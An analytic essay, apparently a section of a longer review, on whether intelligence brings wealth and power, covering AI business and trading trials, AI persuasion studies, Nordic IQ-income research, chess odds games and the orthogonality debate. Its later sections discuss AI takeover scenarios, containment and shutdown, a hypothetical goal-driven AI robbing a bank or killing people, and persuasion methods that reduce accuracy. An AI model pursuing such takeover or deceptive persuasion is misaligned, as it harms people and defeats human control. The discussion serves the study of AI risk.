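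In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little, though it sold nothing. But 77 hours is very short for a new business, the rules banned contacting strangers to find customers, and no human founders tried the same task for comparison. The result is better evidence of how hard it is to find customers in three days than of which model is the best entrepreneur.

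A model that trades on a financial market doesn't need to find customers. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 held in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Qwen3-Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) about 5%. The other four, including GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), lost between 30% and 63%. Luck could account for much of the ranking, because each model had only one short run and borrowed money magnified every gain and loss.

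### Larger models and persuasion

In politics, an agent has to persuade people more often than it has to bargain. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, showed messages from 24 models to 25,982 people. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

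Skill can make more of a difference in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased the shift in people's views by about 1.6 percentage points. If that trend held, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points, which could decide a close election but wouldn't enable a model to talk every person into whatever it chose.

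Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Filling a conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Voters who noticed the false claims might stop listening, though a single conversation can't show this.

Models can already out-persuade ordinary people who are paid a bonus for succeeding. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person offered such a bonus tried to steer them toward a right or wrong answer. They followed Claude's advice about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%, even though following bad advice could cost them money.

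### How much is left to gain

In haggling over a price, nobody can get more than the other side is willing to pay. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy against their programmed opponents, and Opus 4.6 earned about 76% as much as that strategy would have. Even a perfect negotiator could therefore have earned at most about 31% more against those opponents. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the best models left only about 1% of the surplus unrealized. A superintelligence could still have pushed for a larger share of the surplus, but it could hardly have increased the total.

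The simulated vending machine leaves much more room for improvement, since a strong strategy would earn about four times as much as GPT-6 Astra did. A real business has no such fixed limit, because its owner can invent a new product or move into another market. An agent far more capable than today's models might gain most there, by finding opportunities that nobody has thought of, though its customers would still have to want what it sold.

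## Do the most intelligent people become the richest and most powerful?

Researchers can quickly test how well an AI model does in business by simulating a year of running vending machines, but learning how intelligence affects a person's career takes decades. In Sweden, Finland and Norway, researchers can avoid that wait because the armies tested the cognitive ability of most young men for many years, and those scores can be matched with later income records.

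Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages and cognitive test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men. Men with higher wages had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although Linköping University (2023) notes that they earned twice as much as the next 2%.

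The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. Among accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to differences in ability. Thijs Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably play a major role in who earns the most.

### Is Sweden unusual?

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) finds no such plateau among Finnish men. The two countries look very similar below the top tenth of earners, but in Finland ability rises increasingly fast toward the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored on average at about the 60th percentile of the test, men at the 90th at about the 68th, and the top 1% at about the 80th.

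Terviö then did a larger study, *Steeper at the Top*, with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. It covered over 350,000 men from Finland and over 350,000 from Norway. They found nearly the same pattern in both countries, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The best-paid 1% scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and men with median earnings scored half a standard deviation higher than the lowest-paid 1%. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores.

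Nobody has fully explained why Sweden differs. One possible explanation is the Swedish army's scoring of ability from 1 to 9. The top score covers roughly the best 4% of people, so someone who is one in 25 gets the same score as someone who is one in 10,000. But the Finnish army's scale had the same ceiling, and the curve hardly changed when Terviö used finer scores.

The Finnish earnings data were also flawed, because Statistics Finland had replaced each wage in the top 1% with the group's median to protect privacy. That would tend to hide a steep rise at the top, so it can't explain why Terviö found one.

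The Swedish sample was smaller and more selective. The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) quotes the study's description of its data, which began with 670,203 men who entered the labor market between 1991 and 2003. Keuschnigg and colleagues kept only Swedish-born men who had taken the compulsory test and whose careers they could follow for 11 years around the age of 40. This left only about 590 men in the top 1%. Their average score should still be accurate to within about a fifth of a point on the nine-point scale, so chance might explain the small dip but not the whole plateau. When Terviö also kept only Finns with a full 11 years of earnings, the results changed little.

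Tax might matter more, because a successful business owner can often take his income as dividends instead of wages, and a study of wages would then miss much of it. Bastani and Waldenström (2022), in *The Ability Gradient in Tax Responsiveness*, found that high-ability Swedish business owners shifted income in response to tax rules. If the ablest owners do this most, wage studies will understate the incomes of some of Sweden's cleverest rich men. But Finnish owners have similar incentives, and Terviö's results barely changed when he left out income from self-employment.

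He also wondered whether future top earners in Sweden had put less effort into the test. Swedes took it before their service began, whereas Finns took it in their first weeks as soldiers. He had no evidence for this explanation and called the difference between the countries a mystery.

The Swedish plateau is probably not a general rule, because evidence from two other countries, with far larger samples, goes against it. But the three countries' results differ less than the argument over them suggests. In all three, the best-paid 1% were only about one standard deviation more able than a typical man. About one man in six is at least that able.

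### What very able people earn

Whether very high intelligence guarantees success depends on what happens to very intelligent people, and the average ability of top earners is a poor guide to that. Suppose that 50 men out of 1,000 are exceptionally able, and that 20% of them get a very highly paid job, compared with 2% of the other 950. Exceptional ability makes a man ten times as likely to get such a job, yet 19 of the 29 men who get one are not exceptional, because there are so many more unexceptional men.

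The highest earners can even be less able on average than the people just below them, although greater ability still raises average income. Suppose 100 very able men become doctors and earn €90,000 each, while 1,000 moderately able men start companies. Twenty of the founders get lucky and earn €400,000 each, and the rest earn €40,000. The doctors earn nearly twice as much as the founders on average, but the only men who earn more than the doctors are the 20 lucky founders, who are moderately able.

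Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this can happen even if everyone follows the same career. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains one of their models, in which each success makes the next one more likely. An early lucky break improves a moderately skilled person's record much more than it improves the record of the most skilled people, who would succeed nearly every time anyway. Moderately skilled people are also far more common, so the lucky ones among them can outnumber the most skilled people at the very top.

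Swedish studies of how much able people earn found no plateau in earnings. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review of this research, describes two of them and concludes that the link between ability and earnings was fairly stable across the range. In one, earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers and at a similar rate everywhere else. In Finland, Terviö found that earnings rose with ability in an almost straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly more steeply above that. So among men who are already well above average, the more able still tend to earn more.

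The gain is an average, and individuals vary widely around it. About a quarter of the Finnish men at the 10th percentile of earnings had scored higher than the typical man at the 80th. Terviö also found that scores on a test of personality traits, such as self-confidence and interest in leading, rose with earnings in almost the same way as cognitive scores did. The two kinds of score were only moderately correlated, so they measure partly different things.

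Pay also depends on where a person works. Wages in finance rose enormously over several decades, but Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, used Swedish ability scores and found no improvement in the talent of finance workers, either on average or at the top. This is evidence against the explanation that wages rose because banks were hiring cleverer people. Someone who entered the industry at the right time could become much richer than an equally able engineer.

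### Why the richest person is seldom the cleverest

*The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) analyzes Swedish data in which cognitive ability accounted for about 5% of the variation in men's earnings, measured in proportional terms. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a single test at 18 measures ability imperfectly.

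To see what a correlation of this size implies, take a town of 1,000 people and suppose that the correlation between ability and earnings is 0.4. Suppose also that both follow a bell curve, once earnings have been converted to a suitable scale. The highest earner will typically be about 3.24 standard deviations above average in earnings. His expected ability is only 0.4 times as far above average:

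0.4 × 3.24 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations, or an IQ of about 119.

Nearly 100 people in the town have a higher IQ than that, and the highest IQ is about 149. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation between ability and earnings | Top earner's expected IQ | People in the town with a higher IQ than that | Chance that the top earner is also the cleverest |
|---|---|---|---|
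| 0 | 100 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 0.22 | 111 | about 240 | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 119 | about 100 | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 139 | about 5 | about 20% |

Even if the correlation between intelligence and income were 0.8, far higher than anyone has found, the top earner and the most intelligent person would be different people four times out of five. With a correlation of 0.4, the most intelligent person in a town can expect to earn more than about 90% of the others, a large advantage but far from a guarantee.

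The calculation assumes that the link between ability and earnings is equally strong at every level. If it gets stronger near the top, as it does in Finland and Norway, the most intelligent person's chances are somewhat better than these figures.

### Wealth and investment income

Much of what makes people rich does not come from wages. Bastani and colleagues therefore used the records of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975 to compare earnings from work with income from capital, such as interest, dividends and profits from selling shares or houses. A man who scored one standard deviation higher earned about 20% more from work and, by their estimate, about 60% more from capital. He was also more likely to have some capital income.

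Part of this advantage comes from family. When Bastani and colleagues compared brothers, the link between ability and capital income fell by about two-fifths, and the link with earnings from work fell by about a fifth. Inheritance made little difference. They also allowed for education and occupation, which accounted for about 85% of the link with earnings from work but only about 70% of the link with capital income. Apparently, able men earn more at work mostly because they study longer and enter better-paid occupations, but they also do something else that raises their capital income.

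Some highly intelligent people choose better investments. From 2005 to 2007, a boom period when listed shares returned about 15% a year on average, each extra standard deviation of ability was associated with an annual return on shares about 0.8 percentage points higher. For houses, the difference was only about 0.14 points.

Personality mattered less for capital income than for earnings from work. Army psychologists had interviewed the same men and rated traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. These ratings predicted earnings from work about as well as cognitive ability did, but predicted capital income only about half as well. Being likable might help someone with an employer, but it doesn't raise the interest on a savings account.

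Still, ability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in capital income too. Despite the 60% difference, capital income varies so much between people that it is not unusual for an able man to have nothing invested.

An earlier American study, Jay Zagorsky's *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (2007), used a long-running survey of baby boomers. Each extra IQ point was associated with a few hundred dollars more income a year, but Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth after adjusting for income and other differences between people. The adjustment may explain much of this result. If intelligent people become wealthy by earning more, comparing people with the same income removes most of the advantage he was looking for.

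Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, add that Zagorsky could have missed a nonlinear relationship. They used a British study that has followed people born in a single week of 1970. Ability at age 10 had a correlation of 0.21 with household income at 46 and 0.13 with savings. Both correlations are weak, and the weaker link with savings fits Zagorsky's finding better than it fits the Swedish one. But savings are only one part of wealth, and half the people in this sample had £6,000 or less.

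### Clever investors

Stock markets are a good place to look for an advantage from intelligence, since an investor doesn't need anyone to like him or agree to deal with him. In *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011) matched IQ scores from the Finnish army with a complete record of Finnish households' share trades between 1995 and 2002. They compared men with the top score, roughly the best 4% of the population, with men who scored below average.

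The top scorers' portfolios returned 14.8% a year, about 2.2 percentage points more than the low scorers'. A gap of that size could arise by chance about 8% of the time. If it were real and lasted 30 years, a top scorer would end up with nearly 80% more money than a low scorer who started with the same amount. The two groups took similar risks, so the gap was not simply a reward for holding riskier shares.

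The gap grew to 4.9 points a year once Grinblatt and colleagues also accounted for when people were in the market, and this larger gap is much less likely to be due to chance. Timing hurt the low scorers during the technology bubble, for example. Men with above-average scores were entering technology shares in large numbers until the second half of 1999. After that, most newcomers had below-average scores, and they kept arriving through 2000 and 2001, around and after the peak.

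Top scorers also made fewer of the mistakes common among small investors. They were less likely to buy whatever other small investors had been buying, and more likely to buy a share when its price was at its lowest for a month. They were better at using losses to reduce their taxes, so their advantage was probably larger after tax. The published version, Grinblatt and colleagues' *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012), reports that top scorers also got better prices when they traded.

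But they didn't avoid these mistakes entirely. Most investors are reluctant to sell a share that has lost money. Suppose a man has to sell one of two shares and would be equally willing to sell either, except that one has fallen by more than 30%. According to the 2011 estimates, a man with the lowest score would sell the loser 20% of the time, and a man with the highest score 29%. Someone without the bias would sell it half the time.

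The traders in the study were ordinary people trading for themselves, about 29 years old on average, so it can't show how much a professional gains from being exceptionally clever. Medallion's returns suggest that the most skilled traders can do far better, although the fund also depends on a large team, fast computers and borrowed money.

### Politicians, chief executives and managers

Intelligence helps people gain power as well as money. Mollerstrom and Seim note in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution* (2014) that more able people are more likely to vote and to take leadership positions. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues examined every local and national politician in Sweden and found that they were on average clearly more able than the people they represented. The politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, so family privilege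 doesn't fully explain the difference.

Chief executives are above average too, but not by as much as their pay might suggest. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared the army scores of Swedish chief executives with those of more than a million other men in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The typical head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5% on a measure that combined cognitive ability, height and the psychologists' ratings of personality.

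A country has far more people in the top 5% than it has large companies. Adams and colleagues calculated that for every chief executive of a large company, there were more than a hundred other managers with a better combination of these traits than the typical chief executive. Ability may make someone one of many candidates, but other factors, such as experience, contacts, ambition or luck, must explain who gets the job.

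High intelligence might even make a leader seem worse. For *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton studied 379 middle managers at multinational companies. Colleagues rated how each manager behaved as a leader. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell.

Simonton had predicted this in the 1980s. He reasoned that a leader who is much cleverer than the group may propose solutions or use language that the others find hard to understand. His model puts the best IQ for a leader at about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. That is 118 in a group with an average IQ of 100 and a normal spread, and 148 in an equally varied group with an average of 130. On this theory, a manager who is too clever to lead a group of salespeople well might do very well leading physicists.

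This is the closest that leadership research comes to supporting the exclusion claim, but it is far from proof. A sample of 379 managers can't include many people with an IQ far above 120, so the decline depends on relatively few people. The ratings also measured how managers seemed to their colleagues, not what their teams achieved. And all of these managers had jobs, so their companies had not shut them out. If the finding holds up, very clever leaders might still succeed by explaining their ideas better or having someone else explain them.

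### Differences within the top 1%

We can't learn much about exceptional intelligence from most of these studies because their tests were too easy to measure it. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for students about to enter college. Children who would all have got nearly everything right on an ordinary school test got widely different scores on the SAT.

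Those differences predicted what the children later achieved. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), by Kimberley Robertson and colleagues, compared the top and bottom quarters of the most able 1%. The top quarter were more likely to earn a doctorate, publish scientific research, hold a patent and have an income in the top 5%. This is evidence against the popular idea that extra intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120.

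The same pattern holds for invention in Finland. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7% of men with the highest score on the army's visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median.

But most exceptionally able people have fairly ordinary careers. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell followed up 1,650 members of the Johns Hopkins study, all of whom had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning as children. At around age 50, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. These rates are many times higher than in the general population, but still represent a small minority of the group.

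Many of the most intelligent people presumably never tried to become rich or powerful. A mathematician who turns down a job at a bank to stay at a university may be getting what she wants, even though a study of income would count her as less successful. The claim that very high intelligence guarantees success would be easier to test if researchers knew what each person was trying to achieve, but army records and tax returns don't include that.

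## Does the human record tell us about minds far above the human range?

Even complete records of what people wanted and what they got would include nobody far more intelligent than the cleverest person alive, so using them to predict how a superintelligence would fare means extrapolating a long way. That extrapolation may be reasonable if people's power has never depended much on their individual intelligence. But if people are all very similar compared with a superintelligence, we may learn very little from the differences between them.

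### Power that comes from other people

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of ordinary ability in the United States today. Alice might spend a whole day fetching a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Geniuses in Bob's society live much as he does. His advantage over Alice comes from what other people discovered and built before him, and from the banks, markets and communications that let millions of people work together.

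Grace concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as any person could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but wouldn't have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The AI might not even get its larger share, because the money it earned would probably go to its owners.

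Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, says that people get power by having the authority and trust to make others collaborate with them. He says Donald Trump is powerful because the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, gives him authority. Patel thinks people misunderstand this because of games like Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning and leave out almost everything else.

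He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who points out that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Jones's explanation is that intelligence benefits other people too, since cleverer societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him.

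The national figures are controversial. Many come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who often relied on small or unrepresentative samples. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the research on sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn had missed many studies with higher scores. International school tests have better samples, but rich countries can also afford the food and schooling that raise scores. Averages also tend to correlate more strongly than individual figures, because individual luck mostly cancels out across millions of people. So the contrast would exist to some extent even if intelligence had no benefits for others.

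Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that people owe their power mostly to technology rather than biology. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people with simple software at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Claude out-persuaded people in the quiz experiment, but they were not trained persuaders, so the result doesn't settle whether AI can persuade much better than trained people.

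Grace adds that people's abilities improve as their tools do. An AI that makes pictures by itself would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She thinks having an ability built in helps most with quick, minor tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone choosing a mortgage has time to use a calculator.

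### How wide is the human range?

The usual reply is that all of this evidence comes from people who are nearly identical. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, though a human's is about three times as large, yet humans are vastly more powerful. Chimpanzees survive largely where people leave them some forest. They can't protect themselves by refusing to deal with people, because people can cut down the forest without their consent. If a superintelligence were as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, a comparison between people with IQs of 100 and 130 might be almost irrelevant.

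Grace doubts that the comparison with apes shows the power of individual intelligence. Some of the differences between human and ape brains may help people communicate, so each generation can build on what earlier ones learned. She also points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and don't obviously have more control over their environment than gnats do. However, elephants can't talk or make tools, so they have few ways to use their intelligence to control anything.

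She also disputes that people are nearly identical, citing chess ratings. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% against them. The best human players are rated about 2,000 points above the worst. Guesses of the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800 points. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997, so they took about forty years to cross the human range.

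This shows that human ability at chess varies a lot, partly because of practice, but it doesn't show how much better than the best human a player could be. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the strongest human player ever, has been rated 2,853, and one estimate for the program Stockfish 14 is 3,549. This gap is much smaller than the one between Carlsen and an ordinary amateur, yet Carlsen could expect to score only about two points in 100 games against the program.

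### One AI as an organization

A reader commenting on Patel's essay accepts that groups are more powerful than individuals, but replies that a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself, and the copies can share memories and everything they have learned. AI systems may also communicate more easily with one another than with people. If the reader is right, the lone AI that Patel thinks is unlikely to prevail and his automated company could be the same thing.

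Grace partly agrees. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, so her argument may leave them at least as likely to outcompete people. She thinks much depends on how much thinking they can do in total. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

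If the Manhattan Project employed 100,000 people for three years, it used 300,000 years of human work. A single AI thinking ten times as fast as a person would need 30,000 years to do as much, but a million copies would need only 11 days. In practice they would take far longer, because much of the project consisted of building and running enormous factories. Faster thinking might improve the design of a factory, but it wouldn't make the concrete set faster.

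Copies also need computers and electricity, which cost money. They may all make the same mistakes, which a varied group of people might catch. When they run on one company's computers, a government can stop them all with one order, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Chess with missing pieces

It is easier to measure how much intelligence can make up for a lack of resources in chess, where a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain what they mean by intelligence in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Carlsen is smarter than someone at chess, he can beat them with fewer resources. The larger the difference, the more pieces he has to give up to make the game even.

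In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, tested how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up to make the match even. Titotal won nine games out of ten when the program started without its queen. When it started without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one.

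The approach that worked was to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. A queen is usually counted as 9 points, so titotal started the queen games with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights raised the advantage to 50%, with 27 points against 18, and left a simpler position with fewer ways to go wrong. titotal concluded that there will always be some lack of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

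But Stockfish is designed to find the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly, and a player without a queen has already lost against such an opponent. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the alternative using rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is safe against anyone, but paper wins more often against someone who always plays rock. Versions of the program Leela Chess Zero made for odds games take this second approach. They avoid exchanges and steer the game into unusual positions, even when a perfect opponent could punish them.

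*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes an experiment in which searching longer eventually made a chess program worse at playing without its queen. Against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose to 35% when it examined 800 positions per move, but fell to 25% when it examined 20,000. With the longer search, it found replies to its own traps that the opponent would probably have missed, so it stopped setting them. Joshi's new method let the program search further for its own moves while still assuming a fallible opponent, and its win rate at 20,000 positions was then 82%.

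Such programs can now give large odds to very strong players. The table combines results from The Spectator's *Man and machine*, Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura was the world's second-ranked player, and Jeffery Xiong is a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700.

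| Program's handicap | Human opponents | Speed | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
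| Queen, in return for a knight | Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drew the match |

Time to think helps people a great deal. With a rook missing, the program played at a rating of about 2,900 against people in blitz, but only about 2,300 against people with 90 minutes each. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would score half the points with an extra rook, as would a player rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. Without the extra rook, the player rated 2,400 could expect about one point in 750 games against a program as strong as Stockfish 14.

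Using an extra rook to win takes great skill. In the slow games, the people who beat the program when it played without a rook all had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, and some people lost with an accuracy above 90%. This fits Kaufman's observation, which titotal quotes, that a handicap is worth less to weaker players because they are likely to lose their extra piece. People with far more resources than a superintelligence might likewise lack the skill to use them.

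People might also not get enough practice against a dangerous AI, because they might not survive their early losses. Xiong had a losing record against the program on his first day but went on to win 20–14 overall.

Some of the results probably overstate how strong the programs are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning online often stop or take on harder odds, while those who are losing keep playing. People also tend to copy the program's fast pace. The slow games are better evidence because the players had prize money at stake and mostly used real boards.

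The real world differs from chess in ways that could help either side. titotal thinks secret information, new technology and opportunities for betrayal favor the more intelligent side. But people, unlike chess players, could call in allies, refuse to play or switch the opponent off, and they might start with an advantage much greater than a queen. Their advantage would be greatest if they discovered the danger early, while the AI still relied on them for electricity and computers.

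Limiting an opponent's options can also reduce the value of its intelligence. One commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds data, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess before, beat the program on about the ninth try when it played without its bishops and knights. The commenter won by exchanging pieces until the program had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one. The same approach might work on an AI with narrow access to the world, if people can be sure they know every action it could take.

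### When more thought stops helping

A greater intelligence can win at chess even if it starts without a rook, but it can't win at noughts and crosses against a careful child, who can always force a draw. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Some tasks have little headroom because people already do them almost perfectly. An AI might design a slightly better fork, but most of a fork's value comes from having prongs and a handle.

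Weather forecasting has little room for improvement for a different reason. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large ones. If they double every two days, halving them adds two days of useful forecasts, and making them 1,000 times smaller adds only about 20. Even this is optimistic, because errors at small scales grow faster. A superintelligence might make better use of the same measurements, but it couldn't work out from them what nobody had measured.

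If social life is as hard to predict as the weather, even clever long-term plans will often fail. An agent might deal with this by acting more often instead of planning further ahead, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting it. But this requires a continuing supply of information and the power to act on it, which people may be able to withhold.

Whoever gets ahead in a contest can benefit greatly, because even a small advantage can decide who wins. The benefit may disappear once everyone has the same help. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defense lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. A superintelligence with no equal would keep its advantage, but it still couldn't win more than was at stake, as in haggling over a price.

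Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance in the tasks that matter for power, but she calls this an open question. She expects especially large gains where the speed of human thought limits the work, and where people use inefficient methods. Arithmetic was an example before calculators, because people can keep only a few digits in mind.

### Mathematics and commerce in 2026

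AI has made much faster progress in mathematics than in running businesses. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A month earlier, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model, without human input, had found the core of an algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. But when three of the leading models of late 2026 started 15 small businesses, they lost money on all of them.

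Mathematics suits a system that is good at reasoning but has little else. A proof doesn't need customers or anyone's trust, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. A computer can often check a proof, which also makes it easier to train a system on mathematics. By contrast, a new business has to find people who want what it sells, and its owner may wait months to learn whether an idea was good.

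Lack of room for improvement can't explain the weak results in commerce. Even the best models earn far less in the simulated vending business than a strong strategy would, so better decisions would still help a lot. The comparison with mathematics also isn't entirely fair, because AI companies have worked hard on mathematics, some of the models behind the proofs were internal ones that nobody had tested at running a shop, and the 15 businesses had very little time to succeed.

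The mathematical results also don't show that AI is far above human level even in mathematics. Grace imagines that several people can solve math problems of difficulty level 9, but nobody can solve one of level 10, even by working together. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem would then surpass all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematicians. Building an atomic bomb was different, because thousands of people could each do a small part of the work. How much a slightly superhuman AI could achieve therefore depends on whether a task needs one excellent idea or a lot of labor.

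Many practical problems persist even though people have the technical knowledge to solve them. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama recalls an engineer at an AI company who expected AI to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that engineers already know how to build a good water system. The obstacles are residents who don't want to pay more, workers who fear for their jobs, shopkeepers who don't want the street dug up, and armed gangs that resell water at extortionate prices.

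He says that a superintelligence might understand these problems but could not overcome them. This goes too far, because human politicians and engineers have built water systems despite similar opposition. An able negotiator could offer the workers new jobs, or schedule the digging for the shops' quietest months. But such offers require money and authority, and they won't satisfy a gang that profits from the shortage.

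### Does the risk argument use two meanings of intelligence?

Success at mathematics and success at getting one's way seem to be different things, yet people use the word "intelligence" for both. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a similar ambiguity undermines the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. They give that argument two premises:

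- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon think the premise about control concerns general intelligence, meaning all human mental abilities at a much higher level, while the premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They think an AI with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhuman at ethical reasoning, so it might realize that its goal was bad and change it.

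Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI that wants only to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it working out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think it is arbitrary to assume that an AI that can see everything relevant to its goal would never question the goal itself.

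Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would need a standard for comparing the two. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would think the question through and keep its goal.

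An exception is when changing the goal would produce more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maker's code. It promises an enormous heap of paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip maker refuses. The paperclip maker agrees and rewrites its goal, but it does so for the sake of paperclips, not because it has discovered that ecosystems matter more.

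Häggström says that the Go player could consider the idea that keeping promises is better, and reject it. By the AI's only standard, a promise that doesn't affect its games is neither good nor bad. If "better" means something independent of its goals, such as following the Ten Commandments, the AI could agree that murder breaks them, but this would affect its behavior only if it cared about following them. Häggström admits that his argument leaves some questions open if there are moral truths that hold whatever an agent wants, but he still thinks the risk argument is well worth taking seriously.

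His reply is convincing about goals, because one can understand an ethical argument without being moved by it. But it doesn't establish that a superintelligent AI would be out of human control. An AI could be superb at finding ways to reach its goals and still depend on people for its computers, its electricity and permission to act. Whether it could escape that dependence is a factual question about how far greater intelligence can make up for people's control over those things.
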